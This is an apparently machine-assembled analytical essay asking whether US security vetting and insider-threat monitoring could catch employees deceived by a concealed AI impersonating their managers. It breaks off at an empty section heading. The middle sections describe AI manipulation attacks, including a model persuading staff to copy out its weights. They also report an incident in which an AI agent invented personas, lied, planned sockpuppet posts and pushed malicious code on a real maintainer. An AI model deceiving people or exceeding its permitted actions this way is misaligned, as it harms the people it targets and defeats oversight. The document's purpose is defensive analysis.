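# Whether loyalty vetting and insider-threat monitoring can catch deceived employees

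## The checks and the employee they would have to catch

Personnel security means deciding whom to trust with sensitive information and monitoring the people who already have access to it. In the United States, officials use background investigations, recurring records checks, polygraph tests at some agencies, rules that require staff to report worrying behavior, and software that records computer activity. Many companies run some of the same checks. Officials designed most of them to catch spies, leakers and saboteurs, who know what they are doing. But an AI system that can pass for a colleague in writing could deceive a loyal employee into doing the same kind of damage in good faith.

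In a hypothetical case, a systems administrator at a government agency holds a security clearance, the official permission to handle classified information. An AI system impersonating her manager sends her a request to copy a dataset to a partner organization's server. The wording is right, the project exists, and making such copies is part of her job, so she makes the copy.

The deceived employee is a loyal member of staff who does harm by following instructions she believes are legitimate. The instructions come from a concealed AI source, an AI system that appears to be a person or an authorized process, or that hides its purpose.

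### Five routes for one file

The same dataset could reach the same server in other ways. A malicious administrator copies it because she wants money, or revenge for being passed over for promotion. A careless one mistypes the destination, or knows the rule on transfers and skips it. A coerced administrator means no harm but knows she is serving an outsider, because the outsider is threatening her. And if a thief has her password, the log may show her account copying the data while she is asleep at home.

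The deceived administrator is hard to classify because she shares something with each of these people. Like the malicious one, she makes the copy deliberately, in person and with her own credentials. But she bears her employer no ill will, and she may not have broken any rule she knows of. She differs from the others in having a false belief about who is asking for the copy.

The administrator does not fit comfortably into official typologies. *Defining Insider Threats*, a guide from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), divides unintentional threats into negligence and accident. It classes clicking a link in a phishing email as an accident, along with mistyping an address. But the administrator made no such slip, because she did exactly what she set out to do.

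*Unintentional Insider Threats* (2014), by the CERT Insider Threat Team at Carnegie Mellon University, comes closer. It defines the unintentional insider as someone with authorized access who, without malicious intent, "unwittingly causes harm" or makes serious future harm substantially more likely. The team added "unwittingly" to an earlier version of the definition to stress that such people largely do not understand the effect of what they do. Malicious intent, on this definition, requires an intention to cause harm, so a guard who knowingly skips a badge check and thereby lets in an arsonist does not have it.

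The team had collected 110 cases, of which 44 involved phishing or other social engineering (tricking people into helping an attacker). In 23 of the 44, the attacker used malicious software; the other 21 relied on stolen credentials. Either way, the trick gets an outsider into the system, and the outsider does the harm. The administrator, however, carries out the whole attack herself, using her own permissions, so lessons from ordinary phishing only partly apply to her case.

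In *Unintentional Insider Threat*, Greitzer, Strozer and colleagues review research that points to job stress, time pressure, fatigue and heavy email loads as reasons well-meaning people do such things. These working conditions affect loyal employees as much as anyone. The paper's own collection had only 35 usable cases, nearly half of them accidental disclosures, and Greitzer and colleagues call the results preliminary.

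### What the official definition includes

President Barack Obama signed Executive Order 13587 on October 7, 2011, after WikiLeaks released thousands of classified documents. The order requires every agency that operates or accesses classified computer networks to run an insider-threat program, which combines personnel, security and computer data to find staff who may do harm. It also set up the National Insider Threat Task Force to develop a common policy and minimum standards, which the White House issued in November 2012.

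The policy's official definition, reprinted in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents*, describes an insider threat as the danger that a person with authorized access will use it, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm US security. A person acts unwittingly when they don't know that their act serves someone other than their employer, so the administrator falls within the definition. The task force describes someone like her in its fact sheet, which warns that adversaries may deceive an insider into advancing their objectives "without knowingly doing so".

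Much of the language surrounding these checks describes deliberate wrongdoers rather than deceived employees. In *National Insider Threat Policy and Minimum Standards*, the memorandum that issued the policy, Obama named espionage, violence and unauthorized disclosure, and wrote of "insiders who misuse their access". The policy requires training about the risk from "malicious insiders". In explaining how detection works, the task force refers to "potentially malicious behavior", although it adds that the person may have no malicious intent and may need help or training.

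So the definition includes deceived staff. Wording alone cannot settle whether the instruments also cover them, because an audit log records a file transfer the same way whatever threat its designers had in mind.

Official guidance has only recently addressed AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide* reports that CISA revised its *Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* on September 9, 2026, for the first time since 2020. The new material covers AI-written phishing and deepfakes (fabricated audio or video of real people) that outsiders might use on employees. Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026) lists the recommended steps, which are to train staff on AI use, secure existing tools, classify sensitive data and review the agreements that govern system use. These steps might prevent a deception or limit what it can reach, but none gives a monitoring office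 a new way to recognize an employee who is acting on one.

### What each check reads, and when

Before a person gets access, investigators conduct a background investigation, and officials weigh the findings against the adjudicative guidelines, thirteen criteria for holding a clearance. Continuous vetting then repeats part of this work for people who already have access, through automated, recurring record checks. A new record, such as an arrest, triggers a response.

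In a polygraph examination, an instrument records breathing, sweating and pulse while an examiner asks questions, typically about secret contacts or undisclosed misconduct. A security interview can cover the same topics without the instrument. Agencies use these checks before granting access, at intervals afterwards, or when a particular concern comes up.

Cleared staff must report certain facts about themselves, such as foreign contacts, as well as worrying behavior by colleagues. This check depends on somebody noticing something and deciding to report it.

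User activity monitoring records what an identified person does on an employer's systems. Behavioral analytics software compares that record with a baseline, the normal pattern for the user or a group of similar users, and scores how far the activity departs from it. Depending on how the employer sets them up, these tools can raise an alert during the activity or afterward.

The insider-threat program brings the results together. *Full Operating Capability*, a one-page document from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), describes a program that has implemented all 26 minimum standards. In such a program, offices that hold data automatically send it agreed trigger events. Trained staff in a central hub put anomalous behavior into context and decide whether to refer the matter to someone who can act on it.

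The minimum standards list the files that program staff should be able to read, including personnel security files, polygraph reports, travel records, foreign contact reports, financial disclosures, payroll and disciplinary files, network audit data, print logs and records of unauthorized removable media. Most of these describe a person's history and circumstances. The deceived administrator's circumstances have not changed, so any sign of what she is doing would be in the smaller group of records that describe what people do at work.

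### Four meanings of "catch"

To say that a check would catch the administrator could mean four things, and arguments about the subject often slide from one to another.

An employer could avoid hiring someone who will later be deceived only if something in her past indicated that she was more likely than other people to believe a false request.

A program could flag the administrator before she acts, which is the declared aim of the US programs. ODNI describes the goal as to "intercede with an employee before a crisis occurs". This approach assumes that trouble becomes visible some time before the act. But the administrator is not in crisis, and any build-up lasts only from the message's arrival until she presses the key, perhaps a few minutes later.

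A control could stop her during the act by blocking the transfer or holding it until a second person confirms it. This would work without anyone knowing her state of mind. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues Updated Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* lists the revised guide's features of an effective program, which include controlling and tracking access to limit harm from both deliberate and accidental actions.

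Investigators could also explain the loss afterwards. They will quickly trace it to the administrator through the logs, since she used her own account and hid nothing. Finding the concealed AI source behind her actions is harder, and if they don't look for one, they may conclude that she is the thief. Security Today reports that CISA cites research in which insider incidents took an average of 81 days to contain. By then, a copied dataset has long since left the organization.

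### A test for every check

Four quantities describe how well a check identifies the employees it is meant to find. The detection rate is the share of those employees it flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of all other employees it flags. The base rate is the share of the workforce made up of employees the check is meant to find. The likelihood ratio is the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate.

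Suppose ten of an employer's 1,000 staff act on deceptive instructions in a given year, a base rate of 1%. A check flags five of those ten, a detection rate of 50%, and 99 of the other 990, a false-alarm rate of 10%. The likelihood ratio is 50% / 10% = 5.

The ratio states how much a flag should change anyone's mind. Before the check, the odds that a given employee is one of the ten are 10 to 990, or 1 to 99. A flag multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio:

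odds after a flag = odds before × likelihood ratio = (1 to 99) × 5 = 5 to 99

That matches the head count, in which five of the 104 flagged people are deceived, or a little under 5%. Most of the flagged people have done nothing wrong, but the flags still give the security office some information.

If the check instead flags only one of the ten deceived employees and the same 99 others, both rates are 10% and the ratio is 1. One of the 100 people flagged is deceived, which is 1%, the same share as in the whole workforce, so the check does no better than picking employees at random.

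A check can single out deceived employees only if they differ from ordinary colleagues on what it measures. If they don't, the check is equally likely to flag either group (a likelihood ratio of 1), and neither more staff nor a lower threshold will help. A lower threshold would flag more deceived employees, but also more of everyone else in the same proportion.

A deceived employee has to be compared with an ordinary colleague. If a check flagged spies at twenty times the rate of honest staff, that would be an excellent result, but it wouldn't show whether the check would flag the administrator, who is honest as far as she or anyone around her can tell. The colleague should also do similar work, because copying a dataset to an outside server stands out for an accountant but may not for a systems administrator.

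The ratio depends on the request as well as the check, and whoever writes the request chooses what to ask for. The ratio rises if the request is for something the employee has never done, and falls towards 1 if it resembles last month's legitimate transfers.

It could even fall below 1. Greitzer and colleagues cite research that links agreeableness with greater susceptibility to social engineering. If agreeable people also collect fewer complaints in their personnel files, a check that relies on complaints would flag deceived employees less often than their colleagues. This is a guess, and even the link between agreeableness and susceptibility is uncertain, but it shows why a clean file may not be reassuring.

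### Whether the checks can work at all

People who think the checks must fail to catch a deceived employee usually argue from intent. Their argument holds for checks that look for signs of intent or pressure, but activity monitoring does not seem to rely on such signs. *What Do We Know About the Psychology of Insider Threats?* (2024), a literature review, finds that taxonomies typically separate malicious from non-malicious insiders by intention. Investigators look for debts, hidden contacts, lies and grievances because these bear on motive, or on the pressure that somebody could put on a person. A deceived employee has no more of these than her colleagues do, so the likelihood ratio for each should be about 1.

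The opposite view is that monitoring can catch deceived employees, because some checks record only what people do. A transfer to an unfamiliar server looks the same whether the person behind it is a spy or a dupe. The task force says that insider-threat programs "target anomalous activities, not individuals". *Insight into Insiders and IT* (2018), an academic survey of ways to classify insider threats, offers some support. It describes a detection-oriented taxonomy that leaves out intent and so applies to both malicious and unintentional cases.

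Monitoring software that cannot distinguish a spy from a deceived employee also cannot distinguish a false request from a real one if the manager might well have asked for the same copy. Detection then depends on whether the act is unusual for the employee. Rex Booth, security chief at the identity-software company SailPoint, says in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) that when someone is using legitimate credentials, it is very hard to work out whether malice, a mistake or a compromised account lies behind the activity.

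A middle view is that the checks work in part. Some deceptive requests will be odd enough to trigger an alert. It also helps the employer that a deceived employee, unlike every other kind of insider, has nothing to hide. She will answer questions truthfully, she can telephone her manager, and she can report a request that bothers her without incriminating herself. Mika Aalto, whose company Hoxhunt sells security training and so has an interest in the matter, tells SecureWorld that employers should treat staff as a "human sensor network" instead of relying on surveillance.

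This seems the most plausible of the three, but employees can report only what they suspect, and a successful deception arouses no suspicion, at least until the copy is made. Honest reporting may catch mainly the clumsy attempts. It is hard to say how many it catches, because the CERT Insider Threat Team found that unintentional cases go mostly unreported and that the available reports usually lack detail. The team asked for a confidential database that would also record near misses, like those that hospitals and manufacturers keep. An administrator who hesitates, calls her manager and deletes the message would count as a near miss, but without such a database there is little record of her case.

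## How a concealed AI could direct a loyal employee

The administrator will copy the dataset for a concealed AI only if four conditions hold: the AI can get a message to her, the message appears to come from someone entitled to make the request, her permissions allow the copy, and nobody checks with the supposed sender before she makes it. An employer can stop the scheme by reliably preventing any one of these conditions, however skilled the AI is.

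### Which conditions workplaces meet

Permissions are the easiest condition to meet because employers give people the access their jobs require. In most organizations, somebody can already move the data or change the code that an attacker targets. Some employers require two people for sensitive actions, so the AI has to deceive both, or deceive one and rely on the other approving without checking.

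A concealed AI could easily reach staff in an ordinary office, where anyone with an email address can receive mail from a stranger. An AI system that the employer has installed has even easier access. Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025), in *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, expect people in many roles and at many levels of an AI company to use its internal systems, which makes all of them possible targets. Staff on a classified network with no outside connection are harder to reach. The AI would have to be running on that network already, or contact an administrator some other way, perhaps on a personal phone, where a request about classified data ought to look odd.

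Looking authorized takes more work. An outsider has to learn the manager's name, the project and the tone of the office, and get past any label the mail system puts on external senders. An assistant that reads the team's mail and project files has most of this information, and it may not need to impersonate anyone. If it routinely relays tasks from managers to staff, a false instruction reaches staff through a channel they have good reason to trust.

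Verification probably varies most, both between workplaces and between tasks. A finance office may call back to confirm a large payment before releasing it. Few offices probably do the same for a routine file copy, because the call would take longer than the copying. So an ordinary request is likely to meet all four conditions in many workplaces, at least if it comes from an AI inside the organization.

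### Incentives, persuasion and deception

Dassanayake and colleagues consider a misaligned AI system, one that pursues a goal contrary to that of its developers or users, working inside the company that developed it. They define a manipulation attack as an attempt by such a system to sway employees' decisions towards outcomes that benefit the system and harm the employee or the company. They worry most about an employee helping the system copy its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to an outside server. The administrator's case differs only in what the file contains.

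A concealed AI could manipulate an employee through incentives, persuasion or deception. Incentives, such as a bribe or a threat, change what it is rational for her to do. Persuasion changes her beliefs or values, either by giving reasons that at least look valid or by exploiting emotion and bias. Deception uses lies or omissions to give her a false belief that leads her to act. An attack would often combine these methods.

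An employee who takes a bribe or gives in to blackmail belongs with the malicious and coerced administrators, not the deceived one. Persuaded employees are harder to classify. Dassanayake and colleagues imagine staff whom an AI has convinced that it deserves moral consideration and therefore freedom from the company's restrictions. These staff would act "entirely in good-faith", but they would still be witting, because they would know whom they were helping and probably which rules they were breaking. Colleagues might also notice that their opinions had changed, a clue that the deceived administrator doesn't give.

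In another of their examples, which is closer to the administrator's case, an AI assigned to safety research makes itself useful and then asks for wider access to speed up the research. When researchers hesitate, it points to its good record. Eventually they let it handle its own weights, supposedly for a safety evaluation. Everyone involved knows they are dealing with an AI, and it conceals only its purpose. The researchers approved each step, and each looked sensible at the time.

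### Would such attempts succeed?

Dassanayake and colleagues claim that attacks of this sort would probably succeed if they came in the near future against AI companies without targeted defenses. They argue that models already persuade about as well as people do in some experiments, that larger models tend to do better, and that a model can try to persuade many employees over a long time without tiring. They also argue that competitive pressure on the companies gives the AI an excuse for shortcuts, and that the work is so technical that a false explanation can be hard to check.

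The argument by Dassanayake and colleagues is weakest where it extends experimental results to workplaces. The experiments they cite include debates, multiple-choice quizzes and a test in which models tried to get participants to click a suspicious link or run code. None of the participants was an employee protecting something valuable. Dassanayake and colleagues concede that the models of the time had not shown sophisticated manipulation attacks in real-world settings, so their claim was a forecast, and a fairly confident one given the evidence.

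The argument from scale is stronger, because it doesn't require the AI to be especially convincing. Suppose that each approach to an employee has a 1% chance of success and that the AI approaches 100 employees. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one of them complies is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

But employees who refuse can also raise the alarm. Suppose that the AI approaches people one at a time, that each approach succeeds with probability p, that a person who refuses reports it with probability r, and that one report ends the campaign. The chance that somebody complies before anybody reports is then

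p / (p + (1 − p) × r)

Suppose the AI approaches employees one at a time, each has a 1% chance of complying, and 10% of those who refuse report the request. The AI then has about a 9% chance of finding someone who complies before anyone reports it. If only 1% of those who refuse report it, that chance rises to about 50%. These figures are invented, and if the AI wrote to everyone at once, a report would come too late to help. But the willingness of other employees to report can matter as much as the gullibility of any one of them, and Dassanayake and colleagues don't account for this when they claim that success is likely.

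### An attempt on a real software maintainer

A year after that paper, an AI system did try to deceive a real person into using their authority on its behalf. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what advanced models can do. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking exercise that went wrong between July 25 and 28, 2026. AISI had set seven models to work on two simulated networks in 122 runs. To measure the most the models could do, it gave them open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks.

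In 10 of the 122 runs, the AI agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5, which AISI used in 43 runs, took 17 of those actions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. Willison (2026) notes in *Incident Report*, citing AISI's technical account, that the agent had apparently chosen the project because it mistakenly believed the project was related to the exercise. The agent could propose the change, but one of the project's maintainers had to accept it, so the agent was in the same position as an AI that needs the administrator's permissions.

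The agent researched the maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When an outsider warned publicly that the change contained malware, the agent denied it. According to a summary of the model's reasoning that Willison reproduces, the agent then planned to post support from a second account a few minutes later to make it look like independent feedback.

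The outsider was Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas. He says in NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'*, a syndicated Reuters report, that he took the agent for a human and that the replies made him wonder whether he was accusing someone wrongly. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that he resolved his doubt by running the code in an isolated environment and asking a chatbot to help evaluate it. The maintainer refused the change.

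Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic reveals Mythos 5 tried submitting malicious code to an open-source project*, reports that after a refusal the agent submitted a rewritten version and was still pressing for approval when the run reached its computation limit. AISI later recreated the session, paused the model just before it submitted the code and warned it of the risks. The model submitted the code anyway, after apparently convincing itself that the target was simulated. An employee who turns down one request from such a system should perhaps expect another, possibly under a different name.

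The incident supports Dassanayake and colleagues' view that AI systems will attempt such things. It also makes part of their concession about current models out of date, since the agent deceived real people for many hours without being instructed to deceive anyone. It is only one failed attempt, though, and AISI does not find the failure very reassuring. AISI writes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. It also cautions that it saw only a few events under unusual conditions, and that it can't be sure when the agent understood that its targets were real.

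Refusing was probably easier for the maintainer than it would be for an employee. Maintainers often get proposals from strangers and are supposed to inspect them. The agent posed as a contributor and as a satisfied user, neither of whom could give the maintainer an order. The argument also took place in public, where Demir could see it, whereas a message from the administrator's supposed manager would arrive in private. However, the administrator can call her manager to check, while the maintainer had no comparable way to check on two strangers.

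### Persuasion against human experts

If the administrator hesitates and asks why the partner needs the whole dataset, the AI has to persuade her. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives the best evidence on how well it might do. The paper reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader, and rated it again. They did not know whether the persuader was a human or an AI. A typical conversation took 14 minutes. The researchers compared participants' change in opinion with that of people who had chatted with an AI about something neutral.

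The human persuaders had strong incentives and included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI systems still moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers and 8.2 points further than ordinary people recruited online.

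Hackenburg and colleagues then coached 43 of the debaters, who could practice against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. The AI still led by 4.1 points. Its lead disappeared only when the researchers made it write like a human, sending messages of about 55 words after a delay of about a minute and a half instead of 294 words in less than a second. The AI's advantage seems to come from the number of factual claims it can fit into a conversation, which fell from about 37 to 12 under these constraints.

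An AI that impersonates a manager faces the same constraint. Answering the administrator with 300 words in under a second would expose it, so it has to write less and more slowly, which removes most of its advantage over the experts. This is only modestly reassuring, because the constrained AI still did as well as the coached debaters, and few managers argue that well. An AI that appears openly as the company's assistant doesn't have to limit its length or speed.

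Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. If employees are no better at this, a feeling that something is off will be an unreliable cue to make a phone call or file a report.

The fourth experiment measured behavior by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the neutral conversation, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence.

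When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, the AI's effect on the opinions of those who answered had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations. This fading is an important limit for political campaigns, but it would hardly protect the administrator, who only has to believe the AI until she has made the copy.

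None of this measures whether an employee would carry out a harmful instruction. The participants had signed up for paid conversations with strangers, their jobs and their employers' data were not at risk, and the most they could give away was a pound. Convincing an employee that her manager sent a message is also a different task from changing her view of a policy, and it may take very little persuasion if she has no reason to doubt the message. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that authentication and verification systems may keep a persuasive AI from reaching its targets.

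### What nurses did when a doctor telephoned

Evidence on people at work comes from older obedience research, in which the deceivers were human. Stanley Milgram's experiments had used a forceful authority figure. According to JoVE, a publisher of science teaching material, Charles Hofling and colleagues wanted to know what nurses would do when a doctor made a harmful request with less pressure.

In the 1966 Hofling hospital experiment, a man who said he was a doctor telephoned nurses on duty and ordered a drug for a patient. Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* lists four reasons to refuse: the nurse had never met the caller, hospital rules did not allow medication orders by telephone, the drug was not on the ward's stock list, and the 20 mg dose was twice the maximum on the label. Nurses needed no special knowledge to notice these problems, yet 21 of the 22 would have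 given the drug without hesitation, according to a textbook from Macmillan.

The researchers also described such a situation to 33 other nurses, and 31 said they would refuse. Because these nurses were a separate group, the result doesn't show that any particular nurse misjudged herself, but the gap between the groups is large enough to cast doubt on people's predictions about their own behavior.

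The nurses who complied gave the researchers a reasonable explanation. According to Simply Psychology, they said that doctors often gave orders by telephone and became seriously annoyed when nurses did not obey. There was a written rule against telephone orders, but staff on the ward normally broke it. The administrator's office may have a rule about confirming transfers that staff normally break too.

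Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson repeated the experiment in 1977 with two changes. They used Valium, a drug the nurses knew, and let the nurses talk to their colleagues, as they normally would. Only 2 of 18 obeyed, though this figure should be treated with some caution because it comes from a student's revision card, Get Revising's *Hofling et al. (1966)*. The drop from 95% in the original experiment to 11% is unlikely to be due to chance, even though both groups of nurses were small and worked a decade apart. But because both changes were made together, we can't tell how much each contributed.

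Experienced staff who can consult one another are not necessarily safe. Knowing Valium helped because anyone who knew the drug could see that the order was an overdose. The administrator knows all about copying datasets, but the request she receives has no such obvious error, and a colleague at the next desk would probably find nothing wrong with it either. Talking to somebody helps her only if that person knows, or can find out, whether the manager really asked.

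Real orders of this kind are common enough to study outside experiments. For *When Nurses Obey or Defy Inappropriate Physician Orders*, Krackow and Blass (1995) sent questionnaires to 500 registered nurses about the last time they had obeyed or defied an order that they felt might harm a patient. The nurses could describe only orders they had recognized as dangerous, so the survey would have missed any successful deception.

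Hofling's nurses were doing what their hospital normally expected of them. Since 21 of the 22 complied, compliance can't be the mark of a disloyal or unusually gullible minority. The difference between the two experiments also suggests that the nurses' situation, meaning what they knew and whom they could ask, mattered more than their characters. The personnel files of the 21 would probably have shown little that set them apart from the one who refused.

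## Background investigations and continuous vetting

Investigators gather much more information about a person seeking a US security clearance than a hospital keeps about its nurses. If anything in a person's past shows how she will respond to a false order, a background investigation is more likely than most employers to find it.

### From questionnaire to decision

The administrator applied for her clearance by filling in a long questionnaire about her life, giving her fingerprints and signing releases so that investigators could obtain her records. The investigators compared her answers with the records, interviewed her, and probably spoke to people who knew her. They passed the results to an adjudicator, the official who decides whether the government can trust an applicant with classified information. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) does most of this work.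 Its fact sheet *Personnel Vetting* (2025) puts the agency's share of federal clearance decisions at 85%.

Adjudicators follow Directive 4, *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017). The Director of National Intelligence issued it as Security Executive Agent, the official who sets vetting policy for national security jobs. Adjudicators must apply its thirteen guidelines to the "whole person", which means considering all the reliable information in the file, good and bad. They grant a clearance only if doing so is clearly consistent with national security, and any doubt counts against the applicant.

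When the file contains worrying conduct, the adjudicator weighs nine factors:

- how serious the conduct was
- the circumstances, including whether the person took part knowingly
- how often it happened and how recently
- the person's age and maturity at the time
- whether she acted voluntarily
- whether she has changed since
- her motive
- whether somebody could pressure or exploit her
- how likely she is to do it again

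All nine factors start from something the person has done. The administrator had done nothing worrying when she applied, so her adjudicator had nothing to weigh. The factors about knowledge and motive would matter only after the loss, when they would count in her favor.

A clean file also gets the least attention. The Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body that runs vetting reform, describes software that decides less complex cases without manual review. According to its combined *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* for late 2025, agencies used the software to approve more than 102,000 people that year, a total that isn't limited to clearances. Saving investigators' time for files with problems makes sense, but it means people like the administrator may pass with hardly anyone reading their files.

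Many people also start work before the process ends. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* for the third quarter of fiscal 2026 (April to June 2026) estimates that about 80% of those undergoing vetting do not have to wait for a final decision. The estimate is based on incomplete agency data.

### What the thirteen guidelines look for

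The table sorts the guidelines by the kind of evidence adjudicators seek. The last column assumes that the administrator has led an uneventful life until the false request arrives.

| Group | Guidelines | Evidence that raises concern | Would she trigger it before making the copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allegiance | A (allegiance), C (foreign preference) | Support for espionage or sabotage; acting in another country's interests | No |
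| Foreign ties | B (foreign influence), L (outside activities) | Relatives, property or business abroad; work for a foreign body | Only if she has such ties already |
| Money | F (financial considerations) | Unpaid debts, unexplained wealth | Only if she has such problems already |
| Conduct | D (sexual behavior), E (personal conduct), J (criminal conduct) | Crimes, lies to investigators, secrets that invite blackmail | No |
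| Health | G (alcohol), H (drugs), I (psychological conditions) | Heavy drinking, drug misuse, conditions that impair judgment | Only if she has such problems already |
| Rule-breaking | K (handling protected information), M (use of information technology) | Mishandling data, misusing computer systems | Only if she has earlier lapses on record |

Better investigation would not change the first row. Under Guideline A, there is "no positive test for allegiance", only negative indicators, so adjudicators infer loyalty from a lack of evidence against it. That inference is correct for the administrator, who is loyal and would pass even a perfect test of allegiance.

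Guideline I seems more promising because it concerns judgment. It lists manipulative, deceitful and exploitative behavior, which describes people who deceive others, but it doesn't list gullibility. It does list impulsiveness, and an impulsive person might be less likely to check a request. However, an adjudicator would need fairly conspicuous behavior to raise a concern, and most people who skip a verification call when busy have no history of such behavior.

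Financial records could reveal that somebody has been fooled before. If an applicant lost her savings to a con artist, investigators may well find the debts. Under Guideline F, debts are less worrying when their causes were largely beyond the person's control, such as identity theft or predatory lending. The adjudicator then considers whether she dealt with the debts responsibly. This is fair to victims, who aren't necessarily more gullible than other people, but it gives the adjudicator no particular reason to ask whether she would believe another false story.

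Adjudicators can also excuse ignorance under Guidelines A and E. Under Guideline A, a person who supported a group without knowing its unlawful aims can mitigate the concern by having cut ties after learning of them. Under Guideline E, unwitting association with criminals is a mitigating condition. The directive therefore distinguishes witting from unwitting people, but adjudicators apply the distinction to conduct that an investigator has already found.

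### Manipulation under Guideline B

Guideline B is the closest match in wording. Adjudicators may be concerned about an applicant's foreign contacts and interests if these create circumstances in which she could be "manipulated or induced" to help a foreign person, group or government against US interests. The guideline evidently covers more than disloyalty, since a person can be manipulated into helping without wanting to.

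Under the guideline, adjudicators still look for the manipulator among the applicant's foreign connections. The guideline covers contact "regardless of method" with a relative, associate, friend or other person who is a foreign citizen or lives abroad, if that contact raises the risk of manipulation or pressure. If an applicant's brother works for a foreign ministry, an adjudicator can ask what the brother might persuade her to do. The administrator's file lists no comparable contact because, as far as she knows, the request came from her manager.

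If a misaligned AI inside the employee's own agency wrote the message, Guideline B probably doesn't apply, because no foreign person or government is involved. If a foreign intelligence service operates the AI, the guideline does apply, because she is in contact with a foreign agent. But neither she nor the adjudicator knows this, so she cannot list the contact on a form.

Guideline B also covers counterintelligence information about a person's access, and indications that foreign representatives are trying to make someone more vulnerable to manipulation. If an intelligence agency learned that a foreign service was sending false requests to systems administrators, a targeted administrator's security office could act before she did. But the clearance system would be depending on the intelligence agency to discover the deception.

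Guideline E also mentions manipulation, but it doesn't require the manipulator to be foreign. Its examples are illegal acts in other countries and conduct that would harm a person's reputation if it became known, both of which give a blackmailer leverage. The concealed AI doesn't need leverage, because the administrator is willing to do what she thinks her manager wants.

### Guidelines K and M apply once someone knows

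Guidelines K and M describe what the administrator does. Guideline K covers deliberate or negligent disclosure of protected information to unauthorized people, and Guideline M covers sending it to an unauthorized computer system. Neither requires bad intent, so both can apply to a loyal employee.

If her office had a written rule requiring her to confirm outside transfers by telephone and she didn't call, an adjudicator could reasonably call that negligence, even if her colleagues never called either. Without such a rule, it is harder to say what she neglected. Guideline K also lists "any failure to comply" with the rules for protecting sensitive information, and a failure that damages national security counts whether it was deliberate or negligent.

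She could then try to mitigate the concern. Under Guideline M, it helps if the conduct was inadvertent and was followed by a prompt, good-faith effort to correct it. Guideline K has a similar condition, which applies if the violation was inadvertent, the person reported it promptly, there is no evidence of compromise, and the violation doesn't suggest a pattern. The administrator would struggle to show that there is no evidence of compromise, because by the time anyone investigates, the dataset is on a server that the AI or its operator controls, which is a clear compromise. She might do better with Guideline K's allowances for unclear instructions or for unusual circumstances that are unlikely to recur.

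An adjudicator can't begin this analysis until someone knows that the partner organization never asked for the data. Until then, the log shows an authorized employee making the kind of copy she often makes. Guidelines K and M let the government decide afterwards whether to trust her, but by then the dataset has already been copied.

Records of earlier security lapses may be more useful than most of the file. Both guidelines cover careless security practices that persist after a manager's warning. An employee with several such warnings probably skips checks more often than her colleagues, and so may be easier to deceive. The likelihood ratio for these records could therefore be above 1. But a habit everyone shares, like taking drug orders by telephone in Hofling's hospital, doesn't lead to warnings unless a supervisor objects.

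### How continuous vetting works

The government used to repeat background investigations at fixed intervals. Jones's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, a July 2026 article on a recruitment site for cleared staff, cites a 2017 document that put the interval at six years for a Top Secret clearance and ten for a Secret one. Gambling debts that an employee ran up in the first year might go unnoticed for a long time.

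In 2018 the Performance Accountability Council launched Trusted Workforce 2.0 to replace this system. Under continuous vetting, computers check an employee's identifying details against government and commercial databases throughout her career. According to an ODNI notice, the databases cover finances, law enforcement, terrorism, foreign travel and clearance status, along with civil, criminal and tax records and credit reports. A related FBI service called Rap Back reports arrests in real time. ClearanceJobs' *DCSA is Expanding Rap Back Enrollment Population* describes the service's 2026 extension to more contractor staff, including people without clearances.

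A match in one of these databases generates an alert. According to DCSA's *Continuous Vetting*, staff then check whether the alert is valid, for instance whether the arrested person is the employee and not someone with the same name, and whether it deserves further investigation. If it does, investigators and adjudicators gather the facts. DCSA may then help the employee resolve the problem, or suspend or revoke her clearance.

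At the end of June 2026, DCSA retired the old reinvestigations, with a few exceptions. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* for that quarter shows that agencies had scheduled only 73, down from 7,716 five quarters earlier. *DCSA Revises Continuous Vetting Requirements for Defense Contractors* (Smith, 2026) reports that contractors' staff must still submit an updated questionnaire every five years.

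Continuous vetting looks like a real improvement for problems that leave records. In its report for late 2025, the Performance Accountability Council relays DCSA's estimate that continuous vetting finds problematic behavior three years earlier for high-risk positions and seven years earlier for moderate-risk ones. It does this by shortening the wait between an event and the next records check. In the administrator's case, the records contain no event to find, so checking them more often doesn't help. The old system would have missed her too, because investigators visited only every six years and just a few minutes passed between the message and the copy.

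### Enrollment and the growing pile of alerts

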